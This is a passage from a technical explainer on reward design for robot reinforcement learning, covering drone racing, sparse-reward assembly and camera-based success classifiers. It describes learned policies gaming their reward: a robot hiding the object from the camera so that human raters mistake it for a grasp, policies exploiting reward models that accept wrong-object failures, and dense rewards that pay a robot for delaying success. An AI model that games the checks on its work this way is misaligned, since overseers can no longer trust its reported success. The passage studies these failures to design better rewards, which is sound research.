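Finishing 0.05 seconds sooner thus raises the expected bonus by 28%, whereas for a drone flying alone with γ = 0.985, it raises the discounted value of the bonus by only about 4%. The designer does not have to specify where the drone should save time, so a tighter turn is rewarded as much as a faster straight that saves the same amount.

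The signal fades once one drone is far ahead, since that drone wins almost every lap anyway. The signal returns if the other drone catches up. In the training runs of Pasumarti and colleagues, the two drones alternated in earning more reward. A fixed target time would not adapt. If the designer gave the bonus only for laps under 4 seconds, a drone that needed 5 seconds would get nothing for improving to 4.9.

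This reward scores each drone relative to its opponent, so it cannot show whether both are improving. Two slow drones split the same gate and lap points as two fast ones. A designer still needs lap times or another task metric to measure progress. Training also varied more from run to run than with the dense reward, although all three competitive runs produced strong racers.

Racing against an opponent also produced tactics that were not written into the reward. On the harder track, the drone averaged 5.9 metres a second against a flying opponent but slowed to 5.3 after the opponent crashed, an adjustment Swift could not make. With the opponent out, the drone was certain to be first, so it had less reason to take risks.

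In one race between real drones, the leader entered a gate on a wide path and forced its rival into the frame. The reward formula penalises a drone for its own crashes but not for causing another drone's. That may be acceptable in a race, but a designer who used the same reward for delivery drones would need to add a penalty for causing crashes.

### How sparse the reward is

Pasumarti and colleagues' reward formula gives a drone at least 5 points each time it passes a gate, even if it is losing. A drone flying the simpler track in 5.29 seconds passes a gate every 0.88 seconds, or about once every 44 decisions. They describe the reward as sparse, and at one point say that they reward drones only for finishing a lap before the opponent, but the formula rewards drones more often than that.

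These points matter most at the start of training. Suppose an untrained drone has a 1 in 20 chance of getting through each gate. It would earn its first gate reward after about 20 attempts, but would complete a lap of six gates only once in 64 million attempts. Racing an opponent helps little at that stage because neither drone can finish a lap. The gate points let the drones learn to fly the course, and the competition then rewards them for flying it faster.

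Gate rewards divide the task into steps, but the rules of the race already require those steps in that order. Pasumarti and colleagues added no extra gates to guide the drones, whereas Verraest and colleagues placed invisible gates on their training tracks to enforce the right manoeuvres. The competitive reward still includes assumptions about how to fly, since it penalises fast turning and contact. It is sparser than a progress reward but much less sparse than a single reward for winning.

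### Real drones and unfamiliar opponents

Pasumarti and colleagues also flew the drones on real versions of the tracks without further training. On the simpler track, the average speed of the drone trained alone on progress differed from its speed in simulation by 0.76 metres a second, compared with 0.43 for the competitive drone. The competitive drone crashed less often and was the only one to complete the simpler track with obstacles.

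They suggest, but have not tested, that an opponent exposes the drone to more varied situations during training, which prepares it for the real world. The less prescriptive reward may also have helped, as one did when Song and colleagues compared rewarding progress with rewarding the drone for following a planned path.

Each pairing flew only three real races. On the harder track, the competitive drone won two races against the drone trained alone and rewarded for progress, and the third was a draw after a collision. If two drones are equally good and there are no draws, a given drone will still win at least two of three races half the time.

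On the simpler track, these two drones had the same average win rate against all opponents, although the competitive one did better when they raced each other. It lost its advantage by drawing three races against the drone trained on progress with an opponent. That drone flew badly in the real world and lost to every other opponent, but its unfamiliar behaviour led the competitive drone to crash in all three races, twice while clearly ahead.

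Geles and colleagues studied this weakness on a larger scale. They trained four simulated drones together, each with its own network, and the drones learned to avoid one another almost perfectly. When each drone raced against copies of itself, the average share of the race completed fell to about 60%, because the drones had learned to avoid the particular partners they trained with.

Geles and colleagues then trained a drone against a league of its own earlier versions and 20 other policies. In four-drone races against copies of itself, it completed about 90% of the distance. Its crash rate averaged 23% over races with one to eight drones, compared with 78% for drones trained alone.

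These drones still learned mainly from the progress reward. Being first instead of last among four drones added only about 0.4 points a second, while making progress earned about 13. Combining a dense reward with opponents can therefore work well, although it did badly in the experiment by Pasumarti and colleagues. But this track had no obstacles like the ones in that experiment, so the result does not show that drones trained with a progress reward can handle them.

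Loquercio told NCSA that competition helps when the best behaviour depends on what others do, as in motor racing, and contrasted this with placing a pan on a stove, where the best behaviour is straightforward. A designer could still make two robot arms race to insert a peg, but the race would provide no signal to learn from until one of them inserted it.

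## Assembling small parts from a success-only reward

A robot arm fitting a peg into a socket usually works alone, so it can't learn from narrowly beating an opponent as a racing drone can. If its designer rewards only success, the arm needs another way to reach its first success. Researchers have treated failed attempts as successes at other goals, and have started the arm so close to the goal that a little random movement finishes the task.

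### Relabelling failed attempts

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward was −1 at every step while the object was away from its target and 0 when it was there. An untrained arm nearly always misses, so it gets −1 at every step and has nothing to learn from.

Suppose the target is 30 cm to the right, and the arm knocks the box 10 cm to the left. The program stores this attempt twice, once with the real target and once with the box's final position as the target. The second copy counts as a success. It accurately records how to get the box there, because the target affects what the arm does but not how the box responds. The policy receives the target as an input, so from many such copies it learns to push the box to many places, including the real targets.

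In one toy problem, the program faces a row of switches and has to reach a given pattern by flipping one at a time. The learning algorithm could solve this with at most 13 switches without relabelling, but with relabelling it solved it with 50, which have more than a quadrillion possible patterns. On the three arm tasks, the standard algorithm failed without relabelling and succeeded almost every time with it.

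Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the binary reward with several rewards based on the distance to the target. The agent solved none of the tasks with these rewards, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object did not help either.

They suggest two reasons: a distance reward differs from the success test, and it penalises clumsy attempts. Suppose the box is 20 cm from its target and the reward at each step is minus the squared distance in metres. Leaving the box alone earns −0.04 a step. A beginner's push gets the box to the target half the time and leaves it 40 cm from the target the other half, for an average of −0.08. The distance reward therefore favours leaving the box alone, although pushing succeeds half the time. A precise push would still score best, so this is a bias in the search. In some of the experiments,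 the arm did learn not to touch the box.

The experiment tested only simple distance formulas. Andrychowicz and colleagues noted that other researchers had succeeded with more complicated ones, but thought that designing such a reward could take nearly as much knowledge as programming the behaviour directly.

Relabelling probably helps less with assembly. A box can come to rest almost anywhere on a table, so some of the arm's failed attempts end near each target. A peg that misses its socket ends up on the table or against the tube, and the arm can learn little from those attempts about pushing it in.

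### Starting partway through the task

Even for lifting a box, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the target positions were on the table.

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relies entirely on the choice of starting positions. In one of its tasks, an arm must put a ring on a peg. Rewarding the ring's closeness to the bottom of the peg taught the arm to lay the ring beside the peg, a failure much like getting stuck against the outside of the socket. The program instead rewarded only success and started the arm near the goal. It then found new starts slightly farther away by making short random movements from starts where the arm sometimes succeeded.

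OmniReset, the method that Yin and colleagues published in March 2026, covers the whole task with starts from the beginning of training. The designer specifies the part, its goal positions and the robot's working area, and a program generates four kinds of start:

- The part is on the table, and the gripper is somewhere else.
- The gripper is next to the part, near one of 1,000 computed grasp points.
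- The gripper holds the part in the air.
- The part is partly assembled, and the gripper is touching it.

The program makes the partial assemblies by putting the part in its final place and applying small random forces to dislodge it. It discards physically impossible starting states and stores the rest.

No rule orders the starting positions, but the arm learned to finish from those nearest the goal first and then from farther away. Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three other methods, which still struggled when the part could start anywhere in a wide area, even with 100 demonstrations each. OmniReset did keep two dense reward terms, one for moving the gripper to the part and one for moving the part to the goal.

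### One reward for 20 assembly tasks

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues removed the dense terms from the reward. Their system, AlphaNIST, learns the 20 tasks on a board designed by NIST, the American standards institute. The parts include pegs, gears, nuts and electrical connectors. The smallest are 4 mm across, and some fit with no clearance.

Before training, a program fills a bank with starting states. Each state specifies which part to assemble and the positions of the arm, the board and the part. The part may start upside down on the table, in the gripper, or already partly in place.

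Each simulated arm draws an entry and has up to 15 seconds to finish. Its policy chooses an action 25 times a second from the arm's joint readings, its last action, and point clouds (sets of points on the surfaces of the part, the place where it fits and the robot). None of these inputs identifies the task or the stage it has reached.

The arm earns 1 point when the part comes within 1 mm of its assembled position, and the episode ends immediately. Until then, the only reward term is the control cost on violent movement. An episode also ends, without the point, if time runs out or a joint exceeds the real robot's speed or torque limit.

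The result updates a running success rate p for that starting state. The program then chooses the next start with a probability proportional to:

ε + √(p(1 − p))

The small number ε ensures that every start has some chance. Zhang and colleagues do not give its value, so the table assumes 0.01.

| Success rate p | √(p(1 − p)) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.31 |

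The arm therefore practises 51 times as often from a start it solves half the time as from one it never solves. The square root is the standard deviation of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It is largest when successes and failures are equally common, which is when the arm has the most to compare.

Suppose the bank holds 800 starts that the arm never solves, 100 that it solves half the time and 100 that it solves 90% of the time. Choosing uniformly would spend 80% of the episodes on the unsolved starts. The rule spends 9% on them, 57% on the half-solved starts and 34% on the nearly solved ones. These shares change as the arm improves, because one success in a start's last 100 attempts raises its weight from 0.01 to 0.11.

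The rule comes from success-guided sampling, the method in *A Balanced Data Diet*. For assembly, the paper used a gentler version, in which a start the policy solves half the time comes up about seven times as often as one it never solves. With about a million simulated arms learning to thread a nut onto a bolt, this version reached 70% success, compared with 6% for uniform sampling. On an easier task, inserting a rod, both methods reached about 98% with 256,000 arms, but only success-guided sampling worked with 32,000.

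### Shared and separate policies

Zhang and colleagues compared one policy for all 20 tasks with 20 separate policies, and the binary reward with a dense version. The dense version kept the binary reward and the control cost, and added terms for moving the gripper to the part and for turning the part to its final orientation. Every training run used about 64,000 arms. The success rates cover all the kinds of starting state:

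| Training | Binary reward | With dense terms |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| 20 separate policies (average) | 81.4% | 78.3% |

Each separate policy had as much practice as the shared one, all on a single task. The shared policy still did better with the binary reward, and it used 410 GPU hours, compared with 16,100 for the 20 separate policies.

Most of the shared policy's advantage came from three tasks with small parts: threading an M4 nut (for a 4 mm bolt), inserting a 4 mm peg and inserting a rod. The separate binary policies succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on these tasks, mainly because small parts are hard to pick up from the table. The shared policy also practised on larger parts, and Zhang and colleagues think this helped. If so, the larger parts partly replaced a dense reward by giving the arm an easier version of the task to learn from.

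Success also rose with the number of arms in a separate test of the shared binary policy, from 38.6% with about 1,000 arms to 78.9% with 4,000 and 97.4% with 256,000. The largest run reached only 84.3% with uniform sampling.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies to assemble several parts in one episode, with 15 seconds per part and no reward until every part was in place. They trained a separate policy for each number of parts, and the success rate was 99% with one part, 92% with five and 84% with ten. If each of the ten parts had the same independent chance of success, the 84% rate would imply 98.3% per part, only slightly below the 99% for a single part.

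No one prescribed the order of assembly. In one run, the arm moved a distant USB connector closer, fitted a rod, and then came back to insert the connector. In another, it threaded a nut with unusually small turns to avoid touching the connector next to it. Rewarding the parts one by one in a fixed order would have ruled out some of this behavior.

### Where the dense reward did better

The binary reward was not better on every assembly task in the comparison. On the M4 nut, the separate policy with dense terms reached 45.0%, compared with at most 0.3% for the one with a binary reward. The gap is very large, although the two figures may cover somewhat different starting positions, because Zhang and colleagues give the lower one for random starts.

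The dense policies did worst on the M4 nut out of all 20 tasks, so they also reached at least 45% on the other two small-part tasks. If the separate binary policies scored about zero on all three, they must have averaged about 96% on the remaining 17, which is higher than the best dense policy's 93.6% on a gear. For separate policies, the dense terms seem to have helped on tasks where the arm could not otherwise get started and lowered success somewhat on the others.

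The 17.8% figure also depends on the number of arms. The shared policy with dense terms reached 77.4% with 256,000 arms, compared with about 12% with 1,000 to 4,000. It still did worse than the binary policy at every scale. The scaling tests evaluated each policy with five random seeds but trained it only once, so they do not show how much results might vary between training runs.

Zhang and colleagues tested only one dense reward design. They suggest that its terms favour different partial solutions for different shapes, while the binary reward sets the same goal for every part. The peg makes this plausible because the dense reward's reaching term favours keeping the gripper close to the middle of the part. The policy trained with the binary reward instead learned to put down a peg it held by the middle and pick it up near one end, which left more of it free to insert. This conflict doesn't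 arise with a short nut. The explanation fits the large drop from separate to shared training, but they present it only as a possibility.

### A reward for not finishing

A simpler fault may also have contributed. The dense terms give reward at every step and success ends the episode, so a policy could collect more reward by delaying success, as in the case where leaning the peg on the socket scored more than inserting it.

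Zhang and colleagues multiply each dense term by 0.01 but do not give the range of the terms. Assume that both run from 0 to 1, as the dense terms of Yin and colleagues do. The arm can then earn up to 0.02 a step. Over the 375 steps of a 15-second episode, the dense terms can add up to 7.5 points, compared with 1 point for success. Ignoring discounting and the control cost, an arm that holds a well-aligned part throughout could earn:

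| Behaviour | Dense terms | Success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish after 5 seconds | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hold the part until time runs out | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Hold the part, then finish on the last step | 7.5 | 1 | 8.5 |

Under these assumptions, the dense terms outweigh the success reward even when they are well below their maximum. An arm that is ready to finish after 5 seconds has 250 steps left, so it earns more by waiting if the terms average more than 1/250 = 0.004 per step, a fifth of their maximum.

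The policy would score highest by waiting and finishing at the last moment, which would still count as a success. But the inputs Zhang and colleagues list don't include a clock, so the policy would have trouble timing the finish.

Discounting weakens the incentive to wait. Waiting one more step adds up to 0.02 in reward but reduces the value of success from 1 to γ, so it can increase the return only if γ is above 0.98. Zhang and colleagues do not give γ, but it was probably higher than that, at least for the ten-part task. At γ = 0.98, a reward one minute away would be worth less than a trillionth of a point, far too little to justify the control cost.

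Imitation learning researchers call this problem survival bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents given positive rewards at every step failed to complete tasks that end on success. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a small test for it where an agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode. The agent should keep moving if every step earns +1 and end the episode immediately if every step earns −1.

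This incentive cannot explain the 17.8% by itself, because the same reward applied to the 20 separate policies, which averaged 78.3%, and to the shared policy with 256,000 arms. Training does not always find the highest-scoring behaviour, which may be why these policies did as well as they did. The incentive might help explain why neither result passed 80%, but testing this would require a dense reward without the fault.

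Such a reward is easy to write. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides its dense reward by the maximum episode length, so the total cannot exceed the 1 point for success. For the 15-second assembly task, this would reduce the maximum dense reward per step from 0.02 to about 0.0027. Finishing after 5 seconds would then earn up to 1.33 points, compared with 1 for holding the part until time runs out. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero would completely remove the incentive to delay.

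Whether these terms bias the optimum also depends on the rest of the set-up. Zhang and colleagues say that their weight of 0.01 matches OmniReset, but Yin and colleagues list 0.1, with a success reward of 1. If an OmniReset episode continues after success, the arm keeps collecting the success reward while the part is in place, so it gains nothing by delaying success.

### What the starting states assume

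AlphaNIST's reward contains almost no information about how to assemble a part, but its starting states contain a good deal, because they give the arm examples of half-finished assemblies. Zhang and colleagues accurately describe them as "starting states, not demonstrations", since they include no actions.

That information can be essential. *A Balanced Data Diet* describes a rod-insertion experiment that left out one kind of starting state at a time. Without the starting states near the goal, the trained policies never succeeded. Without those in which the gripper already held the rod, average success when the rod started loose fell from 96% to 64%, because one of three training runs collapsed.

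The designer also has to decide what these starts contain. *A Balanced Data Diet* specifies a grasp point for each task and a path along which the part moves into place. For a nut, the path combines turning with moving down the bolt, so the starts encode the fact that nuts screw on. OmniReset needs less of this specified by hand because it computes its grasps and shakes its parts loose. But Yin and colleagues found that a narrower range of grasps made learning slower and less successful, and warn that the program may find too few grasps on complicated shapes.

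*Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) describes a task in which robot limbs hold a sphere between them. Purely random starts did poorly, presumably because they rarely included a stable hold, but starts generated to satisfy the physical constraints did much better. *FlashRFCL* (2026) takes its first starts from demonstrations and then adds others, because a policy trained on only a few demonstrations learns a narrow range of situations. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) chooses among a fixed set of starts based on the robot's success on each sub-task. It needs no demonstrations or knowledge of the goal's shape, but the task must already be divided into sub-tasks.

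A bad starting state does less harm than a bad reward term because the robot can ignore starting states it does not need. OmniReset's starting states for fitting a drawer into a cabinet include firm grasps, but the trained robot flipped the drawer over and pushed it in without grasping it. A reward for grasping would have discouraged this.

In *Play2Perfect*, Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing grasps for each task. They first trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move simple blocks and cylinders to random positions and orientations, then trained it on assembly with sparse rewards. The hand learned each assembly task in about 2 to 5 hours. Without the first stage of training, it never succeeded in 24 hours, even with a dense reward that covered grasping, lifting and ten points along the route.

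Lum and colleagues then made one task easier by propping up the peg at the start. With the dense reward, the hand now learned the task after more than 100 hours, but it balanced the peg on its thumb, and a push of 10 newtons cut its success rate to about 20%. The prepared hand needed 4 hours and still succeeded more than 75% of the time under the strongest pushes. They still had to decide what to practise. They chose objects that fit the hand and added intermediate goals from the parts' design files, such as lining up the peg before inserting it.

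Starting states also affect what a success rate means. AlphaNIST's 98.2% success rate includes episodes that began with the part nearly in place. If a fifth of the episodes began with a loose part and all the failures occurred in those episodes, their success rate would be 91%.

### Assumptions in the success test

The binary reward also encodes a few of the designer's assumptions. It uses the same 1 mm tolerance for every part, but a standard M4 nut moves only 0.7 mm per turn. If the test measures only position, it can accept a nut that is still 1.4 turns from its final place.

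An unnecessary condition in a success test can do more harm than a loose one. The test in *A Balanced Data Diet* originally accepted a nut only one way up, although both sides are the same. The robot repeatedly dropped the nut onto the bolt and flipped it each time. The researchers suspected that the test was the problem, and the robot completed the task after they removed the condition and adjusted the size of its movements.

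### From simulation to a real board

All of AlphaNIST's results come from simulation. The two methods it builds on have worked on real robots, with mixed success. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, the real robot meshed gears in 94% of trials, inserted rods in 61% and threaded nuts in 37.5%, although the same camera-based policies reached 89% to 96% in simulation. OmniReset's policies succeeded in 85% of real trials with a peg but only 15% with a drawer.

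Some of this gap arises because, among methods that work in simulation, a success-only reward does not favour those that tolerate small errors. Yin and colleagues found that some policies reoriented a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but often failed on the real robot. *A Balanced Data Diet* reports that policies with a clean grasp and a direct insertion transferred best. AlphaNIST's policy also drops and regrasps pegs, and it turns the M4 nut by tapping one side of it. Its most inventive methods may therefore be the hardest to reproduce on a real board.

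Designers can discourage fragile methods without adding reward terms. Yin and colleagues trained several policies and kept the one that succeeded most often when they added random errors to its actions. *A Balanced Data Diet* found that OmniReset's simulated gripper had such high friction that almost any contact held the part. Reducing the friction coefficient from 100 to 2 removed many impossible grasps, but training became unstable at lower values. For the rod, the paper also added random errors of about 1 mm to the positions the policy received, and the robot learned to aim again after a miss.

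## Real robots that must judge success from a camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a joint project with DeepMind to train robots without a handwritten reward. In one task, people watched videos of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object and judged its attempts. The robot learned to move its gripper between the object and the camera, which the people mistook for a grasp.

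In that project, a person repeatedly watched two short clips of the robot and chose the one closer to the goal. The program searched for the reward function that best explained these choices and trained the robot on it. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. But the reward could only reflect what the evaluators saw, and from one camera angle a gripper in front of an object looks much like a gripper around it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators estimate depth.

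A simulator stores the object's true position. The assembly reward of Zhang and colleagues, for example, compares a part's exact position with its goal. A real robot instead has joint readings and camera images, and neither directly gives the position of a loose cable or the state of a half-folded shirt. Even a sparse reward therefore requires either a person who watches each attempt or a success classifier, a model that estimates from sensor data, usually images, whether the robot has completed the task.

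### A classifier from five minutes of examples

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used success classifiers to train real robot arms. One task for their system, HIL-SERL, is to push a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. Before training, an operator spends about five minutes steering the arm with a 3D mouse to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier learns to distinguish the two from camera images. If it keeps making a certain mistake, the operator can collect more examples of the cases it gets wrong. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on test data.

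The arm then earns 1 point when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. Tasks that involve grasping also have a small penalty for using the gripper, to discourage needless grasps.

The examples reflect the designers' assumptions. Luo and colleagues counted the memory card as inserted when it was fully in the slot but not yet locked, because this made the task easy to reset. The computer's owner presumably wants the card locked, which takes an extra push after the learned behaviour ends.

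The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations to shorten the wait for a first success. During training, the operator watches the arm and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to do something it cannot recover from. The program keeps the demonstrations in one store and the robot's own experience in another, and saves the operator's corrections in both. Each update draws equally on the two stores, so the learner often trains on human moves but need not copy them.

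Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections worked best. They warn against repeatedly steering the arm all the way to success, because this makes the algorithm overestimate its chances early in training.

The table compares HIL-SERL with policies that learned by imitation from a similar amount of human help. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
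|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a USB cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% |

A robot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 trials in a row, so these results are consistent with a true success rate of about 97% or higher. Across the tasks with recorded times, HIL-SERL averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 seconds for the imitation policies. The discount factor encourages this speed.

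Luo and colleagues also tested three tasks with less or no human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any task. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% at fitting the dashboard panel. Corrections therefore mattered most where the arm had to react to contact. The trained policy also developed its own strategies, such as lifting both arms to free a jammed panel and then trying again.

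Luo and colleagues did not vary the starting conditions much or test the robots in unfamiliar surroundings. Each new task also requires training from scratch. Newer methods still rely on similar human help. For instance, *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five real tasks with 20 demonstrations and adds live corrections.

### When false successes outnumber real ones

A classifier with high overall accuracy can still give most of its rewards to failures. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains robots on attempts that a model generates as video, and uses a classifier to decide which ones succeed. The classifier was right about 468 of 500 test videos (93.6%). It recognised 268 of the 276 successes (a true positive rate of 97.1%), so it must have rejected 200 of the 224 failures and accepted the other 24 (a false positive rate of 10.7%).

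About half of those test videos showed successes, but a robot that has just started learning fails much more often. The table applies the same two rates to 1,000 attempts:

| Robot's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of rewards that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 486 | 54 | 10% |
| 10% | 97 | 96 | 50% |
| 2% | 19 | 105 | 84% |

If s is the robot's success rate, false successes outnumber true ones when:

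0.107 × (1 − s) > 0.971 × s

This happens when s is below about 10%. Demonstrations and corrections probably help partly because they put real successes into the training data from the start.

The false positive rate per attempt also depends on how often the classifier runs. Suppose it checks 100 images per attempt and wrongly accepts one failed image in 1,000. If the errors are independent, about 9.5% of failed attempts will earn a reward (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The real figure would be lower because errors on neighbouring images tend to occur together. A designer should therefore measure the rate over whole attempts.

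The calculation assumes that the robot keeps failing in the same ways, but training makes any behaviour that earns reward more common, including failures that the classifier accepts. *CriticHack* (2026) tested this with *Robometer* (2026), a model that estimates progress and success from video. On a simulated drawer task, all five training runs with Robometer's reward raised the success rate, but they also made the robot act on the wrong object more often. Five runs with the simulator's success signal raised the success rate at least as much and did not change how often the robot acted on the wrong object.

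Robometer's success test accepted 89% of the failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object, but only 73% of the successes. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. If these acceptance rates also held for those attempts, the test would have accepted about 125 successes and 125 wrong-object failures per 1,000 attempts.

*Robometer* reports a similar fault in a competing model, RoboReward, which often gave its top score when the robot handled something other than the target bowl. When *CriticHack* repeated the drawer experiment with RoboReward, successes and wrong-object failures again rose together. A designer would not see this problem in the model's own scores, and so has to measure success in another way. *GroundedDream* uses the simulator's success signal for its final results or, on real robots, criteria set before the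 trials.

### People as judges

Some outcomes are hard to capture in a few hundred example images. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained robots from the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. People rated each attempt on several aspects of quality, and their ratings were combined into a single label for success or failure.

The reward is −1 at every step before the end, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and −C at the end of a failed one. The penalty C has to be large enough that failing quickly doesn't score better than succeeding slowly. For example, a robot folding a T-shirt has up to 200 seconds and receives 50 motor commands a second. If each command counts as a step, the slowest success scores about −10,000. With C = 1,000, a robot that ruined the attempt after one second would score about −1,050.

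This reward does not measure progress. A second neural network learns from the labelled attempts to predict how many steps remain until success, and the predicted number rises when the robot makes a mistake. Training uses these predictions to mark each action as better than a threshold ("positive") or worse. The policy learns from all the actions together with their marks, and afterwards runs with the mark set to "positive".

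Operators also step in to correct the robot during some attempts, and training marks every correction as positive, which assumes the operator is always right. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that corrections vary in quality, and use them mainly to fix large mistakes and help the robot explore. The robot's own attempts then refine details such as speed.

For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two training rounds, without corrections. Success passed 90% after the first round, and items folded per hour rose by 50% over both rounds. For box assembly, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and output per hour doubled after the second round. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry.

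A stricter success label can also remove a particular fault. Amin and colleagues set up a T-shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The designers did not need a reward term for collars, but they did need people to label the attempts and put the shirt back. At up to 200 seconds per attempt, the two rounds could take 67 hours of robot time.

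### Rewarding steps that resemble past successes

Three methods from 2026 try to give a robot more feedback per attempt. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, use nothing beyond the success labels. They sort the robot's past attempts into successes and failures, then train a network to tell which group a step came from, given the situation and the action. If f is the network's estimate that the step came from a success, the reward is:

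r = success reward + λ log(f / (1 − f))

The program caps the logarithm so that no single step can dominate the total. With λ = 0.1, the value used on a real arm, a step with f = 0.8 earns 0.14 points and one with f = 0.2 loses 0.14. As the robot improves, the program adds new successes and failures to the two groups and trains the network on them too.

The real arm's tasks were to put corn in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, and a person marked each success. The arm started from a policy trained on a large collection of recorded attempts, and the new reward raised its success rate above 80% on all three tasks. With the success reward alone, the arm did not improve on the corn and drawer tasks. In simulation, a large pretrained robot model called π0 needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success with the new reward.

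Tsao and colleagues proved that, if actions have predictable results, any policy that scores best under this reward also has the highest possible success rate. The proof works because a step that once led to success can do so again. When results are partly random, a few lucky successes could make a risky grasp look better than a safe one until the risky grasp has failed enough times.

Even with predictable actions, this guarantee is weaker than the one for potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Two policies that always succeed earn the same success reward, but the added term can favour the one that more closely resembles earlier successes. If those successes all used a clumsy grasp, the added term can reward the robot for continuing to use it.

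The theorem also assumes correct labels. If a failed attempt is labeled a success, all of its steps go into the wrong group, and the robot can then earn extra reward for repeating them.

### Progress models and staged failures

DenseReward, the progress model of Fang and colleagues, uses the current image and two earlier ones to estimate how far along the task the robot is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most recordings of robots show successful attempts, so they provide few examples for training a model to recognise failure. Fang and colleagues therefore made a simulated arm fail on purpose.

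The arm normally reaches for an object, grasps it, lifts it, moves it and puts it down. To stage failures, the program turns off collision avoidance, shifts the grasp point so that the gripper misses the object, or twists the arm while it carries the object so that the object falls. The progress label rises until the failure and then drops. Other attempts include shaky movements or a collision from which the arm recovers. Including recordings from other collections, the data set contains about 27,000 attempts.

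The model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best competing model. Leaving the failures out of training raised the error to 0.131. On recordings of real robots, the error was 0.259, about a quarter of the whole task. The labels assume that the robot should lift the object, so a robot that pushes it into place instead might get little credit.

On a real arm, Fang and colleagues gave a reward of −1 plus the estimated progress at each decision, and dropped the −1 on the decision that completed the task. Compared with training without the progress term, success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from 10 trials. Across both tasks, successes rose from 10 to 15 out of 20, and luck alone would produce a gain this large about one time in ten.

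This reward can favour the wrong behaviour if the model misjudges progress. Suppose the robot holds the ball beside the basket with 60 decisions left, and the model wrongly estimates progress at 0.98. The robot could finish in 10 decisions, but its arm would block the camera on the way and the estimate would fall to 0.5 until the ball was in. Finishing would then earn 9 × (−0.5) + 1 = −3.5, which is less than the 60 × (−0.02) = −1.2 for waiting. The table also shows the totals without the progress term, and with the same estimates used as a potential that drops to zero at the end of the episode. All totals ignore discounting.

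| Reward | Wait beside the basket | Put the ball in |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per decision until success | −60 | −9 |
| The same, plus estimated progress | −1.2 | −3.5 |
| The same, plus the change in estimated progress | −61 | −10 |

Adding the raw progress estimate to the reward biases the optimum by making waiting the better choice. Using the same wrong estimate as a potential subtracts 0.98 from both totals, so the difference between them doesn't change. The estimate can still mislead the search, because the robot is penalised at first for moving its arm in front of the camera.

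### Potentials from compared images

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko learn such a potential from pictures. A model that handles both text and images only has to compare two pictures from the robot's experience and choose the one closer to the goal, whereas some designers ask language models to write reward code. A second network learns a score for each image. If two images score 2 and 1, it predicts that the model will prefer the first with probability e² / (e² + e) = 73%.

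The program converts the scores into potentials between 0 and 0.9, and sets the potential to zero when an episode ends. Finishing a task still brings a net gain because the limit is below the 1 point for success. When new comparisons change the potentials, the program recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored experience.

The comparisons were often wrong. On seven simulated tasks, the models ordered 48% to 75% of the pairs correctly, excluding pairs for which they chose neither image. One model chose the second image at least 80% of the time on all four tasks it was used for, even though the researchers showed it every pair in both orders. On a button-pressing task, the robot learned faster than with a handwritten dense reward, although the comparisons were only 59% accurate. On two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance, the potential still helped slightly.

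Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program that answered correctly at a rate they chose. Even when every answer was wrong, the robot eventually learned to open a door, although it learned more slowly at first than with the success reward alone. They also tested an existing method that adds the learned score directly to the success reward. This method did about as well as the potential on two of five tasks but interfered with learning on the other three.

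In all these experiments, the simulator determined whether the robot had succeeded. A real robot would need a person or a classifier to do that. If a classifier reports success when the gripper merely hides the object from the camera, the robot earns the success reward for hiding it, and adding a potential does not remove that reward.

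## Rewards written by language models

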